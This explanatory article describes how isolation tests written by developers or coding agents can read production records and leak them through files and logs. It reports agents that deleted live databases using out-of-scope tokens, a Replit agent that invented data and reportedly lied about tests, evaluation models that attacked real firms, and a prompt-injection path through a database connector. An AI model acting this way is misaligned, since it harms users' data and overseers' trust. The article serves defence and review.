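# Security risks of AI-generated test code that reads production user data

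## What is an isolation check, and what data does it need?

Much of the software that businesses rent over the internet, such as payroll services and booking systems for clinics, serves many customers from one running system and one database. Each customer is a tenant with its own users and records, but all the tenants' records share the same tables. This arrangement is cheap to run, but a single mistake in the code can show one company's records to another. An isolation check tests for that mistake by acting as one tenant or user and trying to read or change records that belong to another. It passes if the attempt fails.

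Developers write isolation checks by hand or ask AI tools to write them. Either way, the check is a program that can open a database and copy what it finds there. If it connects to the live system, reads production data (the records of real users) and writes that data to a file or log, it has leaked the data, even if its name is something like "verify tenant isolation".

### The parts of a test

Test code runs other code and reports whether it behaved as expected. pytest, a testing tool for Python, divides a test into four steps: setting up what the test needs, running the code being tested, making an assertion about the result, and cleaning up. An assertion is a statement that must be true for the test to pass. pytest's *How to write and report assertions in tests* gives the example of a function that returns 3 and a test asserting that it returns 4. The test fails, and pytest prints the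 3 to show the developer what went wrong.

A fixture is whatever has to be in place before a test acts. pytest's *About fixtures* gives a dataset and a database with known settings as examples. Most teams use continuous integration (CI), a service that runs their tests automatically whenever the code changes and keeps a log of what the tests printed.

A program connects to a database using a connection string, a line of text that typically holds the database's address and the name and password of a database role. A role is an identity with its own permissions. A well-designed application connects under a restricted role that can do only what the application needs. The role that owns the tables can do much more.

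Ordinary database permissions cover whole tables or columns, so keeping tenants apart within one table requires rules about rows. *Row Security Policies*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes how these rules work. A developer writes a true-or-false expression, the database evaluates it for every row, and the query gets only the rows where it is true. Cockroach Labs' *Row-Level Security (RLS) Overview* applies the same idea to a table of invoices from several tenants. Each invoice has a tenant ID, the application passes the current tenant's ID in its connection string, and the rule compares the two.

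### Two meanings of isolation

People use "isolation" to mean both tenant isolation, which keeps one customer's records away from another customer, and test isolation, which keeps a test run away from live systems so that nothing it does can affect a real user. A test named for one kind can violate the other. The same test code can run against a scratch database on a laptop or against the live database, and often the only difference is the address in the connection string.

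A recent failure of tenant isolation shows why it needs testing. Sygnia, an incident response firm, ran a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) on a financial institution's application for signing up new customers. The institution had built the application largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It manages 2 billion dollars in client assets, according to Tarre (2026) in *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data*. Applicants often break off and return before they have an account or a password, so the application gave them a temporary token that let them continue where they had stopped. But it issued a token for an applicant to anyone who presented that applicant's globally unique identifier, the long code that locates a record. One applicant with another's identifier could then reach names, financial details, Social Security numbers and the data of co-applicants.

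The application's security controls expired tokens, limited the rate of requests, and kept an audit log. These controls govern a token after somebody has it, but the code never checked whether the person requesting the token was entitled to it. The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* lists remedies from Sygnia's advice, including a requirement in the prompt itself that the AI tool supply negative tests, which prove that one applicant cannot obtain access for another.

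The evidence is a single case from Sygnia, a vendor that did not name its client and launched a paid AI security service the same day. The Next Web points out that nobody can independently verify the case, and one case can't show how common the flaw is. But the mechanism is simple enough to check without trusting Sygnia. A test that only queried the database would probably have missed the flaw, because the database would have correctly returned the record identified in the token. An isolation check therefore has to start by requesting a token with somebody else's identifier, as a stranger would. It needs two applicants, both of whom can be fictional.

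### A clinic booking system, tested twice

For example, a booking system might hold 40,000 real appointments from 25 clinics. Each clinic is a tenant, and a row-level rule is supposed to let each clinic access only its own appointments. A developer wants a test that checks whether the rule works.

A sound isolation check creates two fictional clinics, A and B, with three appointments each, in a test database. It connects under the same restricted role as the application. Acting as A, it asserts that a count of A's appointments returns three and a count of B's returns zero. Then, acting as B, it asserts that a count of B's appointments returns three.

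The last count is needed because row-level security hides rows without raising an error, so a query returns zero rows whether the rule blocked it or there was nothing to find. If the set-up never inserted B's appointments, or someone mistyped B's identifier, A would see none of them, and without the last count the test would pass even with the rule switched off. The count of A's own rows guards against a missing rule. When row-level security is on and nobody has written a rule, PostgreSQL hides every row from the roles it applies to, so A would see none of B's appointments and the test would pass without this count.

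*Database Testing with pgTAP*, a guide from the web application starter kit Makerkit, follows this pattern with invented users and teams. In one example, a team member counts three documents and an outsider counts zero. The guide requires confirming that the hidden row exists, either by switching to a role that bypasses the rules or by acting as the user who owns the row. Acting as the owner seems better, since that part of the test then needs no role that can see everything. The whole test runs inside a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all, and ends by rolling it back, so the invented rows disappear.

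Tests of writing need other assertions. If A tries to change one of B's existing appointments, the database reports that it updated zero rows and raises no error, so the test has to act as B afterwards and look at whether the appointment is still as it was. If A tries to insert a new appointment under B's name, the database refuses with an error, as Cockroach Labs demonstrates on the invoices, and the test can assert that the error occurred. (Makerkit states at one point that the database silently ignores a forbidden insert as well, but several of the guide's own examples expect an error.)

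The leaking version of the test has a similar name and perhaps a comment about verifying that clinics cannot see each other's data. It has no set-up because it uses existing appointments. It connects to the live database under the owner role, to which row-level security does not normally apply, selects every column of the appointments table and writes the result to a report file. Its last line asserts that the number of rows is zero or more, which is always true.

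| | Honest test | Leaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Six appointments that the test invents | 40,000 existing appointments of real patients |
| Role | Restricted role, acting as A and then as B | Owner role |
| Columns read | The clinic's identifier, in order to count | All of them, with patients' names and reasons for the visit |
| Assertion | Three of A's, none of B's, and B's three exist | The row count is zero or more |
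| Output | Pass or fail, with a count if it fails | A pass, and a file of appointments |

A row count is always zero or more, so this test passes whatever the state of the system. Disabling row-level security on the appointments table of a test database and rerunning both tests shows the difference. The rule stays defined, but PostgreSQL ignores it. The test that checks isolation now finds three of B's appointments while acting as A, and fails. The leaking version still passes, so it doesn't check tenant isolation, and it leaves a file of 40,000 appointments on disk. Rolling back the transaction wouldn't remove the file, because a rollback only undoes changes to the database.

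Of the five points, the source of the data matters most. If the appointments are invented, the owner role and the empty assertion make the test worthless, but the report file contains only six fictional bookings and nobody is harmed. If the appointments are real, every other point affects how much data leaks. Mixed cases are likely to be harder to judge than this one. For example, a test might connect to the live database under the restricted role, print only row counts, and assert something that could fail. It would be a genuine check of tenant isolation but would breach test isolation, with very little data leaked so far.

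### What the verdict needs

The rule that separates the clinics compares the clinic identifier in each row with that of the clinic making the request. It doesn't use any other column, such as the patient's name or the reason for the visit. A test of the rule therefore needs rows with different clinic identifiers, but the other columns can hold any values.

Some access rules depend on several conditions. Makerkit gives an example in which an author can see an unpublished draft, a teammate can see the post only after publication, and an outsider should never see it. Testing this rule takes more invented rows, at least one for each condition, but no real ones. A check on a particular value, such as whether a stranger can read someone's phone number, doesn't need real data either, because the test can put a made-up number in the row and then look for it. Live tables contain oddities that nobody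 would think to invent, such as an appointment with no clinic, but once a developer knows of one, they can reproduce it in a made-up row.

So an isolation check needs only a count, or a yes-or-no answer, about invented records to reach its verdict. It never needs the contents of real records, so a reviewer can fairly ask why a test reads them.

### When a failing check prints the row

Ordinary testing tools can conflict with this principle, because they print contents for good reasons. pgTAP, the tool covered in Makerkit's guide, runs tests inside PostgreSQL. Its is_empty() assertion passes if a query returns no rows. If the query returns any, the assertion fails and the failure message lists them. In the documentation's example, the message contains two users, Jacob and Emily, each with an ID number and a status.

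Suppose the clinic test that uses made-up patients calls is_empty() to assert that A sees none of B's appointments, and a developer later breaks the isolation rule. The check fails and prints three made-up appointments to the CI log, which helps the developer see which rows got through. If the same check ran against the live database, the failure would print real patients' appointments. The test prints nothing while it passes, so months of clean logs are no evidence that it is safe.

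The log may also contain more than the developer saw on screen. By default, pytest shortens long explanations of failed assertions on a developer's own machine, but the code in Debian's published copy of the pytest source turns this off when the tests run on a CI service. According to pytest's *CI Pipelines*, the summary of failures is also printed in full there, and pytest detects a CI service only by checking whether a setting named CI or BUILD_NUMBER has a value.

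Comparing the number of B's rows with zero exposes less data, because a failure message need only report the number of rows found. The developer loses some detail, but that seems reasonable wherever there is any doubt about what the database contains.

That doubt can arise even when the test invents its own records. To check that a stranger sees only their own posts, one pattern that Makerkit recommends passes is_empty() a query for every post by anyone else. This is a good, strict test in a database that contains only invented posts. The same test written for the clinics would correctly use the invented clinics A and B, but if it ran on a copy of the live database and the rule broke, it would print all 40,000 real appointments along with B's three. The query has to name clinic B, or, better, the database should contain no data that would be sensitive in a log.

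## How does a test come to read real users' records?

The connection string determines whether the clinic test reads invented bookings or real ones, but a test file seldom contains one. The test gets a connection from the framework (the ready-made code developers build an application on), which looks up the database's address elsewhere. A reviewer who reads only the test therefore can't tell whether it will read real records.

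### How Rails finds a database

Frameworks differ in the details, but in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications, an application normally has three environments: development, test and production. Ruby on Rails' *Testing Rails Applications* explains that Rails automatically switches to the test environment when it runs tests, and that a configuration file, config/database.yml, sets a database for each environment. If nothing interferes, the tests get their own database, which the developer fills with invented records.

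But an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts, can override the file. Heroku's *Rails Database Connection Behavior*, a guide from a company that hosts web applications, describes this order:

1. If the file has a key named "url" for the current environment, Rails connects to that address.
2. Otherwise, if the environment variable DATABASE_URL has a value, Rails connects to that address, whatever the environment is called.
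3. Otherwise, Rails uses the server, database name, user name and password that the file gives for the current environment.

Heroku's page dates from 2019, but CircleCI, a CI service, also gives DATABASE_URL priority over the file's test settings. Heroku gave the variable priority because developers sometimes leave the address of a local database in the file, an address that doesn't work on Heroku's servers.

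The same rule can send tests to the live system. Suppose a developer of the booking system puts the live connection string in DATABASE_URL to investigate a clinic's complaint, and an hour later runs the tests in the same terminal. The environment is still called "test" and the file still names a test database, but the tests run on real appointments.

The configuration file can also be wrong. Someone may have copied the production settings into the test section to get a failing test to pass, or the "url" key may refer to a variable that holds the production database's address. Rails switches to the test environment by default, but the test runner's -e option runs the tests in whatever environment the developer names. If that is production, Rails looks up the production database.

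In CI, the database address usually comes from a secret, a password or connection string that the CI service stores and passes to its jobs as an environment variable. If the test job shares its secrets with the job that updates the live database, DATABASE_URL may hold the live address in both. This is probably the worst of these mistakes, because the tests then run unattended against real records whenever somebody changes the code.

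Heroku's order also offers some protection. If a team writes the test database's address under the "url" key in the test section, a stray DATABASE_URL has no effect on the tests.

The test and live databases can also be barely separated. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, tells Rails developers to save a connection string without a database name, so that Rails can add the right name for each environment. If a team uses one such string everywhere, the same user name and password open both databases, and only the database name determines which one the tests use. If a small project has one database for both development and production, its tests reach real records even when the lookup is correct.

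### What the Rails guard checks

Since version 5, Rails has included a guard against accidents on live databases. When a developer runs migrations (scripts that create or change tables), Rails stores the name of the current environment in a table in the database. It reads this name before a destructive task, such as reloading all the tables from scratch. In the version 5.1.7 source code, shown in APIdock's *check_protected_environments!*, Rails stops with an error if the stored name is on a list of protected environments, which by default contains only production, or if it differs from the environment in which Rails is running.

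BigBinary, a software consultancy, gives an example in which the development settings point to the production database. The command to reload the tables aborts with a message that this is a destructive action against production. This safeguard works even though the address is wrong, because it relies on a label inside the database. The variable DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK turns it off, so a reviewer who finds that name in a test script or CI configuration should ask why it is there.

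However, the guard has a large gap. The Ruby Toolbox's *RailsDbGuard*, a description of an add-on for Rails, warns that the guard does nothing about actions run from a test or a console. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on the Rails forum, says instead that Rails reads the label before running any tests and aborts if the environment is protected.

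According to the Rails testing guide, the test set-up looks for pending changes to the tables and tries to load the current structure into the test database, which is a destructive task. If the live database's tables are already up to date, Rails probably has nothing to reload and so doesn't run its check for destructive tasks. The leaking clinic test, which only reads data, could then select all 40,000 appointments without an error.

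The add-on closes this gap by comparing the label with the environment whenever Rails opens a connection, so a misdirected test can't even read data. But its developers haven't released an update for over three years, and it would still allow a test run in the production environment, because the label and the environment would match.

A team could write its own similar check that reads the label from the connected database before the first test and stops unless the label is "test". Requiring "test" is safer than refusing "production", because a database that development and production share may be labelled "development" if somebody ran the migrations from a laptop.

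### Credentials and connectors within an agent's reach

These safeguards only work if the test gets its connection from the framework. A coding agent can search a developer's files and run commands, so it can also connect with any password or token it finds.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in a deletion that the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which required a token for Railway, the company that hosted the system.

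Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, a site about software mishaps, explains that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could do anything else. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account, the broadest scope Railway offers, and that the agent's request immediately deleted a production volume, with no way to undo it.

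Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway has since recovered the database and all the customer's data. When asked to explain, the agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, and had not checked. An AI system's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The token's permissions are better established, since Crane and Railway both describe them.

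An isolation check could reach live data the same way. Suppose an agent writes one for the clinics and the test database rejects its password. If the agent then searches the project, finds a working connection string for the live database in a forgotten export script, and uses it, the test will run against real appointments and may well pass.

Users can deliberately give an agent access through a connector, a program that lets the agent query a database or manage a hosting account directly. Abdelwahab describes Railway's connector, which issues short-lived tokens so that none are left in files, and prompts the user to choose which projects the agent can reach. This avoids stray tokens, but the agent can still reach the live system if the user includes it. If the agent then queries the appointments table there to learn what a typical row looks like, it reads real records before it starts writing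 the test.

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 this kind of direct access to the live database of a personal website, along with permission to run commands and fix problems in the database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026; the quotation is the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") describes the incident based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address in the setting for the shadow database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Much of the data was recovered from backups and other sources.

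This is the published case closest to a misdirected test, because the agent gave the tool the address of a live database instead of the throwaway one it was meant to use.

An agent can also reach the wrong system when every address is correct. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Against Claude's advice, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran a course platform, DataTalks.Club, to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

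The state file, which lists the infrastructure Terraform manages, was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it, told Claude to delete the duplicates, and copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file. That now included the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the database about 24 hours later.

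One of the safeguards that Grigorev then added is an automatic job that restores the latest backup into a new database every night and runs a single query to confirm that it works. The query only counts rows, so it exposes almost no user data. But the job leaves a complete copy of the real records in the second database, and a test that connects to this copy reads the same people's data as a test on the live database.

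All three incidents were deletions. None of the accounts describes exfiltration, and none of the agents was running an isolation check. The incidents still show how much an agent can access during routine work, and access broad enough to delete a database is usually broad enough for a test to read and leak its records. Deletions are also much easier to notice, because the website stops working and its owner investigates. A test can copy the same tables to a file without disrupting the website, so published incidents probably under-represent reading.

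### Closed test environments that were open

In some of Anthropic's security evaluations, agents read live data during what was supposed to be a test. Each evaluation requires a model to break into a fictional system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, including six in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

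The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but their machines were connected to it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had noticed.

In the most serious case, Irregular had invented a target company whose name was also the domain name of a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. A developer who makes up a web address or an email domain for a test can run into the same problem, because someone may already own it.

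In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets, but stopped when it identified the company as real. The earliest of these incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. It has reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

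These models were instructed to attack, unlike an agent writing an isolation check. But the people running the evaluations made a mistake that is also possible with a test suite. They described the environment as closed without confirming that it was. According to Anthropic, one measure that could have prevented the incidents was to check every route to the internet carefully before the evaluations began. The equivalent for a test suite is to try to connect to the live database from the test environment, without logging in or reading anything, and confirm that the attempt fails.

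Fortune (2026) compares the incidents with one that OpenAI had disclosed just over a week earlier, in which its models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and a barrier in OpenAI's environment failed, whereas Anthropic had assumed a barrier that did not exist.

OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Meta's models also reached outside systems from a misconfigured Irregular environment. The claim about Meta needs a better source, because the entry's summary is AI-generated and contradicts Anthropic's description by attributing OpenAI's incident to the same misconfiguration.

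### How many tests agents write

Coding agents now write large numbers of tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history), and found traces of agents in 18,375 of them. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. If 60 of 100 pull requests without agents change tests, that means about 71 of 100 with agents do. The overall percentages are almost equal, at 60.1% with agents and 59.4% without, but they don't account for large differences between projects in how much they use agents, or for differences in how much they test.

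Pull requests made with agents more often added tests and less often modified or deleted existing ones. A modified test will often keep its data source, but for a new test somebody has to choose one or accept whatever the framework finds. Adding more tests therefore creates more chances to choose badly, though the study doesn't show how often that happens.

Many tests never open a database because they use mocks, which imitate a real component and return prepared answers. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied over 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents added mocks in 36% of their changes to tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Hora and Robbes see this as a possible weakness because tests with mocks are less effective at checking how real components work together. But it is an advantage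 for the privacy of production data, because a test that gets its answers from a mock database can't read anyone's records.

The size of the advantage is hard to estimate. Hora and Robbes counted mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", which doesn't show whether a mock replaced a database or something harmless like a clock. Neither study measured access to real data, so neither shows how many agent-written tests connect to a live system.

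Mocks are also least useful for the most important tests here, which check that one clinic can't see another's data. In the clinic system, the database enforces that separation. A mock returns whatever rows the developer prepared, so it would show clinic A no appointments from clinic B even if the database's rule were missing. Testing the rule requires connecting to a real database, so the test depends on having the right address.

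## Why would an AI tool or a developer write a test that leaks data?

A wrong address can explain how the clinic test reaches real appointments, but not why it also copies them to a file. The copying has four plausible causes. Whoever wrote the test, human or AI, may have made an honest mistake. A developer may have taken a shortcut or set out to steal the data. An AI tool may have followed instructions that an outsider planted in something it read. Or the tool may have gone beyond its instructions, or misreported its work, without any outsider's help. Each has happened or been demonstrated in software work generally, but almost none of the evidence concerns test code.

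### Honest mistakes

The simplest mistake is to use whatever credential makes the test pass, as the agent at PocketOS used whatever token worked. An agent that reaches the live appointments this way might also save the rows it read to help someone investigate a failure, which would leave a copy of patients' appointments that nobody wanted.

Cyera, a data security company, has tried to count accidents of this kind. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They identified 344 cases of damage by agents, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Agent Guardian, a product it promotes in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

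Halamish and Tokarev define the figure of 188 in two different ways, first as cases of harm without an attacker and later as cases that involved production environments. They also sort their cases into 59 failures of access control, 22 exposures of data or secrets, and 137 cases of damage such as deletions and outages. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Claude did the first sorting, and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

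They describe only about twenty cases individually, and the quality varies. Several are complaints that Claude Code users posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. One user wrote that the agent had deleted much of a Windows drive while left alone for about 40 minutes. Another reported that it had displayed API keys (passwords that programs use) from files it was not supposed to share. The list also includes PocketOS and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live system. The largest exposure named is 3.7 million customer records from an AI chatbot at Sears, but the records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like a setting somebody got wrong than an action by an agent.

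The named cases support the conclusion that agents sometimes damage real systems or expose secrets when nobody is attacking them, but they don't show how often this happens. Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposures are under-reported, because a company may contain one quietly or never notice it. This is plausible and fits their count of 65 deletions and 22 exposures, but it also serves a vendor's interests, and nobody can check it.

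Overly broad access makes these mistakes more likely. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, commissioned by the vendor Cequence Security. Of those leaders, 48.5% were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents only the access the task required.

### Shortcuts and theft

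A developer may know that tests shouldn't use live data and use it anyway, because inventing appointments takes time and the live table is already full of them. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, gives some support for this. It describes people who build software by prompting an AI as working directly on production databases instead of creating separate ones, though this is the company's impression of its customers rather than a measurement.

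A developer who intends to steal the records could write the same test. Surveys of insider incidents, meaning those caused by people or systems with legitimate access, give a rough idea of how common deliberate abuse is. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 heads of security by the security vendor Trellix. At the 587 companies that had an incident, careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse for 29%, and AI or autonomous systems for 28%. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that attributes a similar share to malicious intent (27%), with 53% due to negligence or error and 20% to users who had been compromised or manipulated.

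Neither survey separates out test code. Trellix's categories also mix motives with actors, since an incident that involves an agent may have begun with a person who gave it too much access. Still, carelessness was more common than malice in both surveys, so a mistake is a reasonable first guess about a leaking test. But more than a quarter of the incidents in each survey were deliberate, so theft is not a remote possibility.

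### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how this could expose a database through Supabase's connector, which uses a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack scenario. A company keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, and a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest ones. Cursor reaches the database through a connector whose role bypasses row-level security. In one ticket, an attacker has written instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent obeys, the attacker can read the tokens by opening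 their own ticket.

Three conditions make this possible, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) had described about three weeks earlier: the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an agent that meets all three conditions is open to attack. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. In the Supabase scenario, a read-only connection would prevent it by stopping the agent from writing the message.

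Supabase conceded most of this in its September 2025 reply. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the results, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect AI agents directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised records instead. It also recommended that users approve each of the agent's actions, but warned that they would tire of doing so. It had no report of a customer losing data through the connector. The company now begins its set-up instructions by telling users to read its security advice.

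Supabase restates the three conditions as a model that understands ordinary language, the ability to use tools without supervision, and access to private data. This version omits the attacker's text and a way to send data out, so it covers almost any agent connected to a private database. Willison's version is more useful to defenders because it identifies conditions they can remove.

The clinics' booking system would meet the first two conditions if an agent looked at live appointments before writing a test. Patients type the reason for their visit into a form, so text from strangers is stored in the same table as private data. The test can meet the third condition, because a read-only connection stops an agent from writing to the database but doesn't stop a test that it writes and runs from creating a file or making a network request. This is probably why Supabase still considers prompt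 injection its main concern in read-only mode.

Newer agents may resist these attacks much better. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and reported in August 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation. The evaluation also covered only one company's models and 72 scenarios.

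### The agent that misreported its tests

An agent can also mislead its user even when nobody has attacked it. The best-known example comes from Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he set out to build an app in 30 days with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions, and posted about it as he went.

Gil says in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was making up reports and people and overwriting real database entries with fake ones. On 18 July Lemkin complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and lied about a unit test, a test of one small piece of code. The Register's article, reproduced as AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), quotes this complaint and adds that the agent created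 a database of 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. An Economic Times article, AI Incident Database's *AI goes rogue* (2025), also reports his claim that the agent faked test results.

On the eighth day, the agent deleted the live database despite a freeze on changes. Fortune puts the loss at records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and that it couldn't restore the data. The second claim was false, since Lemkin recovered the database with Replit's rollback feature. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation said the feature covered database changes. The agent had begun inventing people days before the deletion, so it can't have started inventing them to hide the deletion.

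Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without risking live code. The false test results are less certain because they rest on Lemkin's account, while Masad's published statements deal with the deletion and the freeze. Lemkin also said that the agent admitted to lying on purpose, but such an admission is weak evidence, as is the PocketOS agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

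The invented users exposed nobody's data. The false report about a test is more worrying for an isolation check, because an agent could also report that a check used only synthetic data when it had read real appointments. It might be mistaken about which database it had reached, as the agent at PocketOS was about the volume it deleted. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the database, and that advice applies whether the agent was lying or mistaken.

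### Is there a documented case?

No well-known case involves an AI-written isolation check that exported real records. None of the exposures that Halamish and Tokarev name fits this description, and neither do the Replit and PocketOS incidents or the Supabase demonstration. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because most of Cyera's 344 cases remain unnamed and a company that found such a test in its own code could delete it without telling anyone.

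Agents have posted real users' data publicly. *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter article, reports an admission by OpenAI that its agents took 53 images that users had uploaded and put them on public image hosts, which the company didn't know at the time. OpenAI can't notify the affected users because it can no longer match the images to accounts. No test was involved, so the case for worrying about isolation checks still depends on combining separate incidents in which agents used credentials they shouldn't have, sent out user data, and reportedly gave false accounts of tests.

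### What a test's name proves

The leaking clinic test's name, the comments in its code and the summary that an agent writes when it finishes are all claims by whoever wrote them. The computer ignores them when it runs the test, so they can be false without causing an error. A pass is slightly better evidence because it comes from running the code, but it shows only that the assertion held, and the leaking test's assertion always holds.

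Whoever wrote the test may also sincerely believe that it checks isolation on invented data. A developer who copied the wrong connection string by mistake, for example, would confidently say so if a colleague asked.

Most test names are accurate, and teams can't treat every one as probably misleading. The reviewer's job is to compare the name with the code. An isolation check needs only a few invented appointments, so a test that is named as one but reads 40,000 real appointments doesn't match its name, whoever wrote it.

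The way a task is described can influence AI tools as well as people. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* that coding agents carry out harmful actions more often when the actions are presented as routine engineering work. An agent's willingness to write or run a test is therefore poor evidence that the test is safe.

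### Does intent matter?

Whether the leak was deliberate or accidental makes little difference to the patients at first. Their names and reasons for visiting are in a file where they don't belong, and anyone with access to the file can read them. Intent matters later, because a thief will probably use the data, while a file left by mistake may sit unread for months. Even then, the team can't assume that nobody has opened it.

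Intent matters much more for the response, because each cause leaves something different to repair:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A failed connection, then a change of credential; output left in the usual folder | Correct the setting and remove the live credential |
| Shortcut | Messages showing that the developer knew the data was real | Correct the setting and make invented data easier to use |
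| Theft | The developer moved the file somewhere with no work purpose, or ran similar queries outside the tests | Revoke the person's access |
| Prompt injection | Text the agent read contains instructions that match what the test does | Separate the agent from the untrusted text, the live data or the way out |
| Agent exceeded or misreported its task | Clear instructions to the contrary, and no planted text | Restrict the agent's permissions and recheck its earlier work |

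Most of this evidence lies outside the test file. The code can show that the test connects as the owner role, selects every column and writes a report, but any of the causes could produce those lines. Even an unfamiliar network address might belong to either an attacker or a reporting service the team uses.

The best way to separate these causes is probably to check the record of the agent's session, which includes the user's requests, the material the agent read and the commands it ran. The record can show whether the developer asked for real data or the agent chose it, but not why a developer asked. Without the record, a team has to rely on the developer's memory and the agent's account. Investigators often lack this kind of information. In the Trellix survey reported by Help Net Security, 63% of respondents said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said that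 AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

A team that can't determine why a test leaks data can still remove the test's access to the live credential. This prevents a repeat of the mistake or shortcut, limits what an injected instruction can obtain, and doesn't harm an innocent developer. Accusing someone of theft requires evidence of what they did with the file, which the test code can't provide.

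## By what routes do the records leave?

One line of the leaking clinic test copies real appointments to a report file. Records can also leave by routes that don't appear in the test's code, such as the log that a CI service keeps or the conversation in which a coding agent wrote the test. Seven output routes are worth checking separately because they differ in who can read the data, how long it lasts and what evidence remains.

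### Colleagues, providers and the public

Staff or contractors who can open the code or the logs can also see why patients visited a clinic, although their work doesn't require it. Records that reach a contracted provider, such as a CI service or an AI company, are on another firm's computers. A contract limits what that firm may do with them, but the clinics may never have agreed to the transfer. Public exposure is the worst case, because anyone can copy the records, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

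More people can gain access to the records without anyone running the test again. If a company makes a private GitHub repository public, its history and old CI logs become public too. SC Media reports that organisations exposed about 80,000 passwords and keys, about 10,000 of them valid, by accidentally leaving their own GitLab and Docker servers open to the internet. For this reason, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, recommends treating internal repositories as a serious source of leaks.

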